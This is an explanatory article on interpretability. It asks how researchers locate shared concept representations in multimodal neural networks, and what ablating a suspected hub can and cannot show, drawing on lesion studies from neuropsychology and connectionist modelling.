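# Locating concepts in neural networks that take several kinds of input, and what ablating a shared component shows

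## Concepts, components and hubs

A multimodal neural network accepts more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images and text or sound and text. Some of these networks can answer "dog" when given a photograph of a dog, a recording of barking or a written description. As raw data, these three inputs have almost nothing in common. Researchers want to know whether the network processes them through a shared component and, if so, where it is. One way to find out is to remove a suspected shared component and see which kinds of recognition fail.

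In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on what networks compute internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". They allow that a network may also have concepts for which people have no word. Experiments across modalities mostly have to leave those out, because they need labelled pictures, recordings and sentences.

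### From a photograph to the word "dog"

A typical vision-language model has three parts, described here in the notation of *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The image encoder takes a photograph, cut into small square patches, and produces a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, called image tokens. The adapter, which many papers call the projector, converts each $x_i$ into a vector $z_i$ of the width the language model uses. The language-model decoder takes the $z_i$ and the tokens of a written question and produces the answer one token at a time.

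Text needs neither an encoder nor an adapter, because a tokeniser splits it into pieces and a lookup table supplies a vector for each piece. Sound goes in much as pictures do. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines three audio-language models, each of which joins an audio encoder to a decoder first trained on text alone. In one of them, DeSTA2.5-Audio, the developers froze the decoder and trained an adapter to fit the audio to it. This training order is a reason to expect some sharing between modalities. The decoder could process the word "dog" before it was given any audio, and the easiest thing for an adapter to learn may be to convert barking into a form the decoder can already handle.

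Inside the decoder, picture and word pass through the same layers. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out a normalisation step, Barez and colleagues write

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step of the same layer. Unrolled over all layers, the final vector is the starting vector plus the sum of everything that any component has added on the way. This is why removing a component is a well-defined operation in a transformer. An experimenter can strike one term from the sum and let the rest of the network run.

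The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which are the parts of the network that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a weight for every position it can draw on, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. A network needs a mechanism like this to answer "dog" at the end of a question about an image, because the information about the dog starts at the image tokens and the answer has to appear at the last text token.

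The feed-forward block (the MLP in the formula) works on each position separately. In its standard form one can write it as a sum over neurons,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h + b_i)\, v_i + \text{constant},$$

with $\sigma$ a nonlinear function. Neuron $i$ compares the residual stream with its own fixed vector $k_i$, the key. The better the match, the larger its activation, and the more of a second fixed vector $v_i$, the value, it adds to the stream. Newer models compute the activation in a slightly more complicated way, but the second half is the same. Suppose some neuron has a key that matches the stream at a dog's image tokens and also at the word "dog", and a value that pushes the output towards "dog". That neuron would be a natural candidate for a component that serves both modalities.

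Few neurons respond to only one concept. Many respond strongly to several that people would consider unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. For this reason, researchers also study directions in activation space, which combine many neurons, and features. Barez and colleagues define features as structures in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Here, "component" means any neuron, head, whole layer, direction or feature that can be removed or altered alone.

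*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that removing the image tokens covering an object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens on average, impaired identification of the object more than removing 40 random tokens did. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same dependence in three models, both for naming an object and for locating it. The 2024 paper also followed the object's token positions through the layers and found that, late in the decoder, the vectors there often come to resemble the vocabulary entry for what the image patch shows. On average, the vectors matched the correct class word at 23.7% of the object's positions, but this figure uses the best layer for each image, so it somewhat overstates the effect.

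### Present at a place, and used there

Saying that a network represents "dog" at some place can mean two things. The weaker claim is that the activations there show whether the input contained a dog. The stronger claim is that the network uses that information, so changing it would change what later layers do and the final answer.

The residual stream makes it easy to show that information is present at a layer, which is a weaker claim than that the model uses it there. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so information can persist through many layers after the last component that used it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the same gap between presence and use in people. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from recordings across much of the human visual system,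 but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will categorise the object.

*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, takes an intermediate position. It requires that a representation carry the information and that the system be able to exploit it, and it treats successful decoding by a small classifier as a simple test of both. This seems fair as a test of what the system could use, since if a small classifier can extract "dog" from a layer, the next layer probably could too. Testing whether the next layer actually does so requires an intervention.

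Four methods do most of the work in this field.

Probing means training a small classifier, the probe, to predict a concept from the activations at one place in a network, while the network stays fixed. It tests whether those activations contain information about the concept in a form the probe can extract.

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over many inputs, and running the rest of the network as usual. It tests whether performance depends on that component.

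Activation patching means running the network on two inputs, copying the activation at one place from the first run into the second, and letting the second run continue. This tests whether the difference between the two runs' activations at that place can change the second run's answer into the first run's.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations during a run, such as the average activation for "dog" minus the average for "cat". It tests whether adding the vector is enough to make the network report a concept that the input does not contain.

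The names vary. Patching also goes by "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention", and Lin and colleagues write "deactivation" for setting neurons to zero.

In a small study, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) show how far the answers from probing and patching can diverge. They fine-tuned a twelve-layer vision transformer to count from one to ten black shapes on a blank grid, until it made no mistakes. The model has one token per image patch plus a summary token, from which it computes its answer. They probed each kind of token for the count at each layer, then patched the same tokens between an image with two shapes and a copy with one of the shapes deleted.

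In the last layers, probes on a shape's own tokens predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the shape tokens predicted the count poorly, but the answer changed from one to two when the experimenters copied the token of the shape that appeared in both images from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. Probes on the summary token exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching that token had no effect until the last layers.

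The first and third of these results are hard to dispute. The middle-layer result is less secure, because a probe that has to choose among ten counts may do badly even where one and two are easy to tell apart, and a linear probe misses anything encoded nonlinearly. The experiment also used only one small network, artificial images and twenty patched pairs. Still, one clear case of accurate decoding without any effect is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information present in it.

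Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role: ablating, patching or steering a component can establish that it matters to a behaviour without establishing what it does. Suppose that recognition of dogs collapses after fifty neurons are removed. Those neurons might hold the concept, pass on something that other neurons computed, or keep the residual stream within the range that later layers can handle. All three explanations predict the collapse, so choosing between them requires further experiments for which they predict different results.

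### The hub-and-spoke theory

The idea of a hub comes from research on human semantic memory, which is general knowledge of what things are and what words mean, as opposed to memory for particular events. According to a view that goes back to the nineteenth-century neurologists Meynert and Wernicke, this knowledge is spread across the brain regions that handle sight, sound, touch, movement and speech, and these regions are directly connected to one another. On this view, the taste of an apple can bring to mind its look and its name without involving any other region.

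Evidence from patients with semantic dementia challenged that view. In this disease, the anterior temporal lobes (the front parts of both temporal lobes) gradually waste away, and patients lose knowledge of concepts. A patient who has lost a concept tends to fail every test of it, whether the test uses a picture, a spoken or written word or a characteristic sound, and whether the patient has to name, draw or use the object. Other abilities remain fairly intact in the early stages. If damage centred on one region can remove a concept from all modalities together, they may all depend on that region.

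The hub-and-spoke theory turned this into a proposal about architecture. The spokes are regions that each serve one modality. The hub, in the anterior temporal lobes, connects to all the spokes and represents concepts regardless of the modality they arrived through. The theory's proponents have also built a computer model of it and damaged the model's hub to imitate the disease.

The case for a hub, rather than direct connections between the spokes, is that surface features are a poor guide to meaning. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* gives the example of a pear, which is closer in shape to a lightbulb than to an orange. Lambon Ralph, Sage and colleagues (2010) give a more formal example in *Coherent concepts are computed in the anterior temporal lobes*, in which four members of a category have the features ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. No feature is common to all four, and they argue that direct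 connections between features cannot group such items, whereas an additional layer in between can. Their example supports this only weakly, since a single unit that responds to any three of the four features would pick out the group. The argument does hold for categories that cannot be separated from others by a weighted sum of features, and real concepts plausibly include many of those.

Their experiment tested what happens if the extra layer decays. Six patients had to pick out the members of a category, such as cats, from a mixed array. The array held both typical cats and atypical ones, like the hairless sphynx. The wrong choices included lookalikes (a chihuahua), partly related items and unrelated ones. All six patients accepted too many lookalikes, and as the disease advanced they also rejected more of the atypical members. On 18% of trials a patient made both errors with the same concept.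 No patient had difficulty rejecting the unrelated items, so they were not guessing. They could still judge by similarity of appearance, which is about what one would expect from spokes without a hub.

Brain disease does not remove one component cleanly, though, and some researchers have interpreted the patients' deficits differently. One interpretation is that the disease damages visual knowledge. Hoffman, Jones and Lambon Ralph (2012) tested this in *The degraded concept representation system in semantic dementia* by analysing 43 sets of picture-naming results. Familiar and typical items survived better at every stage of the disease, as did items with rich associations of sound, movement or touch. Rich visual detail did not help, and it became a growing disadvantage late in the disease. They concluded that the disease damages the hub first and a visual spoke later, as it spreads backwards.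 Another interpretation is that the left temporal lobe handles knowledge of words and the right handles knowledge of pictures. *Unifying Divergent Conceptions in Nonfluent/Agrammatic and Semantic Primary Progressive Aphasia*, a review, notes that purely one-sided damage occurs only at the start of the disease, and that correlations between tissue loss and test scores cannot establish causation. Magnetic stimulation of healthy volunteers, which is closer to a controlled ablation, suggests that both sides contribute to both kinds of knowledge.

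More recent work treats the hub as less uniform, and possibly as more than one region. *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Models of the Anterior Temporal Lobe* describes a graded version of the theory, in which visual information enters the anterior temporal lobe from below, auditory information enters from above, and the two merge gradually. There may also be several hubs. *Distinctive Functionality of Semantic Hubs*, a preprint on 33 patients with semantic dementia and 20 healthy people, tied the left anterior temporal lobe to abstract verbal knowledge in particular, the left fusiform gyrus to meaning in both words and pictures, and the left posterior middle temporal gyrus to combining the two. Taken at face value, these results make the anterior temporal lobe, the classic hub, the least hub-like of the three. However, the evidence is again correlational, and every patient had damage to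 the anterior temporal lobes, so there may be too little variation there for a correlation to detect.

### A shared space and a shared component

In the brain theory, the hub is both a piece of tissue on which every modality depends and a set of representations in which similar concepts lie close together. An artificial network can have a component on which every modality depends without having such representations, or the reverse, and much confusion in the literature comes from using "hub" for both.

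A shared space is a region of activation space in which inputs with the same meaning lie near each other, whatever their modality. The semantic hub hypothesis for language models is mainly the claim that such a space exists. A shared component is a part of the network, such as a neuron or an attention head, that helps process inputs from more than one modality.

A layer could have one group of neurons active only at image tokens and another active only at text tokens, with both trained so that their values add up to the same direction $u$ when the input shows or mentions a dog. After this layer, a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" would both have $u$ in their residual streams, so their vectors would lie close together and the space would be shared. But because the groups have no neurons in common, ablating the first would abolish recognition of dogs in photographs without affecting recognition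 of the written word. A neuron in a later layer with a key close to $u$ might respond to both inputs, which would make it a shared component, but the closeness of the vectors does not guarantee that such a neuron exists.

The reverse is also possible. A few neurons may respond to "angry" in both a voice and a sentence while thousands of others differ between the two inputs for reasons unrelated to anger. Lin and colleagues raise this as an objection to comparing whole activation vectors, because two vectors can share a handful of neurons even when their overall similarity is low, and high similarity may come from something other than the concept.

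Components shared between modalities may still do different things for each. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of audio-language models, therefore applied two tests to the sets of components that handle a task from text and from audio. The first counted the components common to both sets, which made up 54% to 68% of all the components in either set at the positions of the question. The second used the audio set in place of the text set during a text-only run and checked whether the model still performed well.

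A hub in the full sense must represent the concept in the same way for every modality, and recognition from every modality must depend on it. Some components come close only because of how they are tested. If every test asks for the answer in words, a neuron that merely helps to output the word "dog" will be necessary for answering correctly from photographs, recordings and text. Clinicians had the same problem with patients who could not name a picture, so they asked them to draw, match pictures and use real objects.

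## What removing a hub should do

Before ablating a suspected hub, researchers have to write down which accuracy scores they expect from a hub and which would count against one. Otherwise, those who already believe in a hub can explain almost any result. If recognition falls for images, sounds and text together, they can say the removed component was the hub. If it falls mostly for images, they can say the hub is graded and this was the part nearest to vision. If nothing falls, they can say a second hub took over. Each explanation might be true, but an experiment hasn't tested the hub if any result would have supported it.

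Writing down a prediction before the ablation also guards against chance results. A large network has so many components that a search through them will turn up striking losses by luck. Suppose a network recognises 90% of photographs correctly, and an experimenter ablates 200 different sets of neurons, none of which affects recognition, testing each on a fresh sample of 100 photographs. Sampling error alone would bring the lowest of the 200 scores down to about 81%. Retesting that set of neurons on new photographs would show that the nine-point loss was noise. A written prediction names the components, the replacement value for their activations, the tasks, the smallest fall that counts as a loss, and the fall on the comparison task that would disqualify the result.

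### Five things the component might be

The numbers in this table are invented. The imagined recognition test has ten possible answers, so guessing would score 10%, and the comparison task is a set of simple arithmetic questions in text.

| What the removed component is | Image recognition | Sound recognition | Text recognition | Comparison task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing removed) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
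| Hub | 40% | 40% | 40% | 95% |
| Spoke for images | 40% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| General machinery needed for every task | 40% | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| One of several redundant copies | 89% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| One part of an evenly distributed code | 85% | 85% | 85% | 92% |

Removing the hub lowers scores to 40% instead of 10% because experimenters seldom find every part of a hub, and because the spokes can still rule out some wrong answers. Similarly, the patients with semantic dementia could still reject unrelated items.

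Removing general machinery gives the same three recognition scores as removing a hub, so only the comparison task can distinguish them. Arithmetic in text is a poor choice for the only comparison task, because removing a component that processes every photograph would leave arithmetic intact and look like the loss of a concept from one modality. Each modality needs its own comparison task, such as naming the background colour of a photograph or counting the beeps in a recording.

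Removing one of several redundant copies changes almost nothing, so a null result doesn't show that the component was unused. If the experimenter removes the other copies too, scores should drop suddenly when the last one is removed, to the level expected after removing a hub.

An evenly distributed code behaves differently, and simple arithmetic shows why. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, a chapter on lesioning small networks, describes an output unit that adds up contributions from the units feeding it:

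$$S = \sum_j w_j a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_j$ the strength of its connection. The output counts as correct if $S$ clears a threshold, which he sets at 2.2 for units that should be on. If every contribution is a small share of the total, removing a random fraction $r$ of the units leaves about $(1-r)S$. Take an item with $S = 8$ and another with $S = 3$. After the loss of 30% of the units, the first still has 5.6 and survives, while the second has 2.1 and fails. Accuracy therefore declines gradually as the ablation grows, a matched random set does about as much harm as the chosen set, and the items with the smallest margins fail first.

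A moderate ablation of an evenly distributed code can look like the removal of a spoke. If the network recognises dogs from sound by a narrower margin than from photographs, the ablation will damage recognition from sound first. Equal accuracy before the ablation doesn't exclude this, because two tasks can both have 90% accuracy with quite different margins.

A group of neurons that each serve only one modality can also match a hub's results in all four columns. Experimenters usually remove a set of neurons, and a set of fifty might contain seventeen that serve only images, seventeen that serve only sound and sixteen that serve only text. Removing all fifty would lower all three recognition scores and leave arithmetic intact, although no neuron in the set serves more than one modality. Experimenters can check for this by removing the set in parts. If removing the neurons that respond most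 to images doesn't harm recognition from sound or text, the set was a group of spokes.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have debated for decades what selective losses prove, and their terms apply here too. In a single dissociation, damage leaves one task much better preserved than another. The hub row of the table shows one, with arithmetic preserved better than recognition. But arithmetic may be more robust, so that any damage of that size would have hurt recognition more.

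A double dissociation, in which a second patient or ablation shows the opposite pattern, is meant to rule out the possibility that one task is simply easier than the other. Bullinaria describes a well-known example from reading. Patient KT could read every regular word and every invented non-word but only 47% of words with irregular spelling, while patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest non-words. Neither task can be easier for everyone, so many researchers inferred that reading uses two separate modules, one for known words and one for spelling rules.

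For a hub, the matching experiment is to find other components whose removal destroys arithmetic but spares recognition. Removing a hub should also make recognition from all three modalities fail together, a requirement that doesn't come from this logic. Joint failure is weaker evidence than selective failure because more things can cause it, as the bundle of spokes shows.

Damage to a single shared resource can produce what looks like a double dissociation. Suppose two tasks depend on the same units in different ways, and a lightly damaged network scores 90% on the first task and 70% on the second, while a heavily damaged one scores 20% and 50% (again, invented numbers). Each network does better on a different task, but the lightly damaged one scores higher on both, so the amount of damage can explain the whole pattern. The check is to compare the two ablations within each task. The network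 must score higher on the second task after ablation A than after ablation B, and higher on the first task after B than after A.

Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues (1998) built a network that grouped types of features into regions but dedicated no region to any one category. Local and widespread damage both still produced category-specific losses, and the pattern of losses depended on how far the deterioration had gone.

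Chance can also produce double dissociations. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett lesioned a network with a single mechanism and found apparent double dissociations. They argue that these were the tails of a bell curve, because if a network is damaged at random enough times, a few of the damaged copies will be unusually bad at one task and a few others will be unusually bad at the other. The patients who become famous in the literature are also extreme cases, and an experimenter who ablates many sets and reports the two most striking is selecting results in the same way.

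Removing units from a small network can give misleading results, partly because the network has too few of them. Bullinaria measured each unit's contribution as a share of the total, $w_j a_j / S$. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the whole sum and were cancelled by others of opposite sign, so removing one unit could change the output drastically. With 100 hidden units, very few were that large. When he and Chater enlarged such networks, the apparent double dissociations became single ones, in which regular items withstood damage better than irregular ones. He advises using tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. A modern language model is enormous by this standard, but size alone doesn't guarantee that it spreads any particular concept over many neurons. The residual stream is also a sum, so the same share is worth computing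 for the neurons under study.

Even a large, fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation if two influences balance. Bullinaria trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. Regularity and frequency both protect an item from damage. When each irregular item appeared about 30 times as often as a regular one, removing a few units or connections hurt mostly the regular items, and removing many hurt mostly the irregular ones. With suitable amounts of the two kinds of damage, the cross-over was complete. He says this takes careful tuning, but adds that irregular words in real languages do tend to be the frequent ones. Multimodal training is also unbalanced, since an audio-language model built on a text decoder has been trained on far more examples of the word "dog" in text than of barking in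 audio. Modality and frequency therefore vary together.

### A double dissociation without modules

*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) gives the best-known counterexample to inferring separate modules from a double dissociation. It considers two patients, CAV, who read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and PW, who read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Applied to these patients, the inference would be that the brain has one store for abstract words and another for concrete words.

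Plaut examined a network he had built with Shallice that pronounces words by way of their meaning. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. Hidden layers of ten units each lay between these groups. "Clean-up" layers, also of ten units, sent activity back to the meaning and sound units to pull an imprecise pattern towards a familiar one. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words, some concrete and some abstract. The only built-in difference between the two kinds was that abstract words had fewer features of meaning.

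Cutting connections from the letters to the hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly harmed concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* attributes this to concrete words having more features, which lets them make better use of the recurrent connections through which the meaning units support one another. Abstract words get little of this support, so they rely more on direct input from the letters. The two kinds of damage have these different effects even though no part of the network is dedicated to storing either kind of word.

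Bullinaria replies that there is less disagreement here than the title suggests. The two places that Plaut damaged do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, but whether they are modules depends on the definition, and he would rather drop the term. This seems right. The double dissociation correctly showed that the two places have different functions, but it would have been a mistake to name those functions after the kinds of word that were impaired. Likewise, if removing a set of neurons abolishes recognition of dogs, those neurons may do something that recognizing dogs depends on more than recognizing other concepts does.

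In Plaut's study, the division between the two sets of connections held on average over many lesions, but individual random lesions to either set could hurt abstract words in one damaged copy of the network and concrete words in another. Patient studies have one lesion per brain, but researchers studying artificial networks can repeat an ablation with different random subsets, so they should report more than one.

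Chater, who had worked with Bullinaria on these questions, concludes that double dissociation is not, in general, a reliable way to uncover a system's structure. Each case needs to be judged on its merits, together with other experimental or computational evidence. That evidence is hard to get for the brain, but researchers can read every activation in an artificial network, so they have less reason to rely only on the pattern of losses.

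### Damage that spreads to intact parts

All these inferences from a loss to what the missing part did also assume that everything else went on working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the locality assumption and argues that it is probably false in general. If the parts of a system exchange activity continuously, damage to one changes what the others do. She argues that giving up the assumption leads to a more plausible account of the normal system in three cases: selective loss of knowledge about living things, difficulty in disengaging visual attention, and loss of overt face recognition.

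Two replies accept more of this than they reject. *local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) grants that damage spreads but denies that this implies distributed representations, because neighbouring parts can interact even if each concept has its own place. It adds that many neuropsychologists had already stopped relying on locality. Goel and colleagues (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated*, complain that Farah's treatment is not rigorous enough to evaluate, and ask exactly how her computer models violate the assumption.

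Ablating a component of a transformer doesn't change what earlier components compute within the same forward pass. Later components keep their weights but may receive different inputs, so their activations can change. If the answer runs to several tokens and the ablation changes the first, the activations of earlier components can also change from the second token on, because the changed token becomes part of the model's input.

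Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, had already shown the effects a failure of locality can have. They began with patients who had lost knowledge of living things. One, JBR, identified 6% of living things from pictures and 90% of nonliving ones, which suggests that the brain has a separate store for living things. An older alternative holds that the brain divides knowledge into how things look and what they are for, and that knowledge of living things depends more on appearance. Under that account, patients who had lost only visual knowledge should still know nonvisual facts, such as that cows give milk, but many of the patients did poorly on those too.

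To estimate how much each type of knowledge matters, the researchers had 42 students underline words in dictionary definitions, half marking descriptions of appearance and half marking functions. Living things averaged 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones, while nonliving things averaged 1.57 and 1.11. The network followed these proportions. It had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures, and 80 for meaning, of which 60 were visual and 20 functional. Name and picture units had no direct connections to each other, so activity could pass between them only through the meaning units. The ten living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units each, and the ten nonliving things used 9.4 and 6.7.

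After training, the researchers destroyed a growing share of one type of unit, repeating each level of damage five times. They then gave the network pictures to name and names to match with pictures. They counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other nineteen.

| Damage | Correct for living things | Correct for nonliving things |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
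| 80% of visual units | 22% | 80% |
| 99% of visual units | 5% | 73% |
| 80% of functional units | 100% | 87% |
| 99% of functional units | 100% | 73% |

This is a double dissociation between living and nonliving things in a network that has no separate component for either category. The effects went in the same direction in four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units.

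Damaging only the visual units also kept the functional units from reaching their proper activations. With 80% of the visual units gone, the match between the actual and the correct functional pattern was 0.70 for living things and 0.84 for nonliving things, where 1 is the match in the intact network. Units for meaning help activate one another, and a living thing that has lost most of its visual units has too few left to activate the functional ones properly. A purely visual lesion can therefore take away the knowledge that cows give milk. Anyone assuming locality would have wrongly concluded that the lesion damaged the functional knowledge itself.

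In another experiment, Farah and McClelland left every unit intact and cut only the connections from names to visual meaning. The network still made no errors when given pictures, but when given names it got none of the living things right and 80% of the nonliving ones. All its knowledge was still there and could be reached from pictures. In the invented table above, breaking a route into a hub would give the same scores as removing a spoke, so a loss confined to one modality doesn't show where the network represents the concept.

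In the same experiment, with 80% of the connections removed, the network recognised 66% of nonliving things from their names, fewer than when all the connections were removed. The researchers attribute this to the remaining connections, which sent a noisy pattern that interfered with the rest of the network. Removing part of a component can therefore do more harm than removing all of it.

The simulation shows that a division by type of knowledge is enough to produce the patients' losses. It doesn't show that the brain is divided this way. The result also depends on proportions the researchers chose, though they had measured them independently.

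### Networks built with a hub

In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004) describe the computer model of the hub-and-spoke theory. Each spoke was a layer for one type of information, such as an object's look or name, and the hub was a shared layer connected to every spoke in both directions. The network was trained to take one type of information about an object and reproduce the others through the shared layer. For example, it had to produce a dog's name and properties from its image, and the image from the name. As the researchers removed the shared layer's connections a few at a time, the network lost knowledge across modalities in a way that resembled the progress of semantic dementia.

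The loss across all modalities was certain in advance, since the architecture offered no other route between them. The result is a good reference case for the first row of the table, because the hub exists by construction and ablation reveals it, but it can't show that a network with other routes available would form a hub. How the decline proceeds is more informative. Familiar and typical items last longest in patients with semantic dementia, and nobody builds that order directly into the connections. Unlike JBR, these patients also rarely lose one category more than another, which fits damage to a layer that serves all categories.

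Shtyrov, Efremov and colleagues (2023), in *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model*, criticise this line of modelling as circular. Modellers typically assign patterns of meaning to the part of the network that stands for the anterior temporal lobe, damage the network, find the patterns degraded there, and conclude that meaning has suffered. That follows only if meaning was in that part to begin with. The criticism is fair for models of that kind, but it applies less well to the 2004 network, whose shared layer formed its own representations in training. Even there, the architecture forced everything through that layer.

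They did not assign meaning to any area of their own model. Its twelve areas imitate regions of the left side of the brain. Each has 625 excitatory and 625 inhibitory cells, and the connections follow known pathways. The model learns by strengthening or weakening connections according to the activity of the cells they join, without an external error signal. After training it on words for objects and actions, the researchers damaged the anterior temporal area. Comprehension declined as the damage grew, while word repetition declined less. Repetition is a good comparison task because it uses the same words in the same modality without requiring their meaning.

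But the loss was greater for object words than for action words, as Shtyrov and colleagues had expected because the damaged area is at the top of the model's visual pathway. Destroying connections also did more harm than destroying the same proportion of cells. So an area that contributes to both kinds of meaning can still favour one, and three recognition scores of exactly 40% are the ideal case. A prediction for a real network should include a limit on how unequal the three losses can be before the component no longer counts as a hub.

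None of these networks shows how a network without a hub would have broken under the same damage. To find that out, researchers need to train rival designs on the same material. Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph (2021) compared architectures with and without a hub in *Reverse-engineering the cortical architecture for controlled semantic cognition*. Swapping the architecture is harder with a large trained model, and the nearest substitute is to state what each rival design predicts and look for a test on which the predictions differ.

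### Relearning after damage

Patients also differ from ablated networks in that they go on living with the damage. Someone with semantic dementia keeps seeing dogs and hearing their names as the disease advances, and may relearn part of what is lost. Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* that this relearning, not neuron loss alone, produces the typical order of errors. Patients first confuse close relatives within a category. Later they lose the finer distinctions and confuse the categories themselves.

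Their network is about as simple as a network can be. It computes

$$\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x,$$

where $x$ identifies an object, $W^1$ leads to a hidden layer that stands for the anterior temporal lobe, and $W^2$ leads to the object's features. The objects form a hierarchy, and close relatives share more features. After training the network fully, the researchers deleted hidden neurons one after another until none remained. In one condition they did nothing between deletions. In the other they retrained the network for 200 passes through the data after each deletion.

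Without relearning, the remaining error relative to a naive model was 58% at the broadest level of the hierarchy and 80% at the finest. With relearning, it was 0% and 62.5%. A version with a nonlinear hidden layer gave nearly the same results, with errors of about 52% and 85% without relearning and 3% and 62.5% with it.

A network with $k$ hidden neurons left can keep at most $k$ independent distinctions, because the product $W^2W^1$ has rank at most $k$. Retraining reduces the total error, so it tends to use the remaining neurons for the distinctions that determine the most features, which are the broad ones, such as plant versus animal. Without retraining, the neurons keep their original roles. Training had spread each distinction over many neurons, so each deletion weakens all of the distinctions a little.

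Relearning also biased the network toward frequent objects. When the researchers presented some objects twice as often as others during relearning, the network gave the rarer objects the features of the more frequent ones, much as patients call every animal by the name of the most typical one.

Jarvis and colleagues say that, without relearning, the network loses all levels at once. This slightly overstates the result, because the finest level was already the worse of the two. Their claim also applies only to networks with linear outputs. Rogers and colleagues had used an output threshold, so a weakened feature could still count as present, and they reproduced the patients' pattern without needing relearning. Relearning is therefore one of at least two possible accounts of the disease, and there is little evidence that patients with chronic dementia relearn much.

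Most ablation studies of artificial networks leave the remaining weights as they are, so they correspond to the condition without relearning. They are therefore unlikely to reproduce the patients' orderly progression from "poodle" to "dog" to "animal", and its absence is no evidence against a hub. Retraining would also change which tasks appear to dissociate. Bullinaria notes that relearning from the original training data tends to enlarge the difference between robust and fragile items. Where frequency and regularity have opposing effects, he notes, it can turn a double dissociation into a single one, or even reverse the dissociation in one patient.

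A study that retrains the network after the ablation tests instead whether the remaining components can learn to recognize dogs. Recovery shows that they can, though they may have had no part in the task before the ablation. Recovery within a single forward pass, without retraining, is called self-repair and has other causes.

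## Reading a shared space from activations

Before ablating a suspected hub, researchers need to know roughly where it might be. The easiest way to narrow the search is to give a network inputs that mean the same thing in different modalities, record the residual stream at each layer, and compare the vectors. This takes one forward pass per input and no training or intervention. If a photograph of a dog on a beach and the sentence "a dog on a beach" produce similar vectors in the middle layers, those layers are a reasonable place to search for shared components.

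### Matching and non-matching pairs

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, applied this comparison to translations, arithmetic, logical formulas, images and sounds. Let $M(x)$ be the vector a model produces for an input $x$ at some layer. If $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its caption and $y'$ the caption of some other photograph, the hypothesis predicts

$$\mathrm{sim}(M(x), M(y)) > \mathrm{sim}(M(x), M(y')).$$

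As their measure of similarity they used the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The vector at the last token position stood for the whole input. They compared two similarities because a single cosine is hard to interpret in a space with thousands of dimensions. A value of 0.6 may be high or low, depending on what unrelated inputs score. In practice, they averaged over many matching pairs and subtracted the average for non-matching pairs at the same layer.

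The translation experiment used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese versions and four language models. Activations for a sentence and its translation were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held even for BLOOM, a multilingual model without a dominant training language. The image experiment used 1,000 photographs and their captions with two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon. The sound experiment used 1,000 ten-second clips and labels such as "duck quacking" with SALMONN, an audio-language model. In both, activations were again more similar for matching pairs than for non-matching ones.

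Wu and colleagues say these models were trained only to predict the next token, not to make matching inputs similar. This is slightly overstated for LLaVA, whose image encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained to give photographs and their captions similar vectors. Chameleon doesn't use CLIP, so it is the better evidence.

A matching pair can also be more similar for reasons other than meaning, such as shared words. Wu and colleagues controlled for this when they compared sentences with logical formulas for their meanings. The formula for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" identifies Eleanor as the seller and Evelyn as the recipient. Swapping the two names changes the meaning but keeps every word. The correct formula was still closer to the sentence than the swapped one, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

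Matching a photograph to its caption can't rely on shared words, but it is an easy test when the alternative is a random caption. If the photograph shows a dog on a beach and the random caption describes a kitchen, the model can pass by representing only the beach. A test for "dog" in particular should use a caption about a cat on a beach as the alternative. Comparing each layer for images with several layers for text also helps, since image tokens may come to resemble text only late in the decoder.

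### The logit lens

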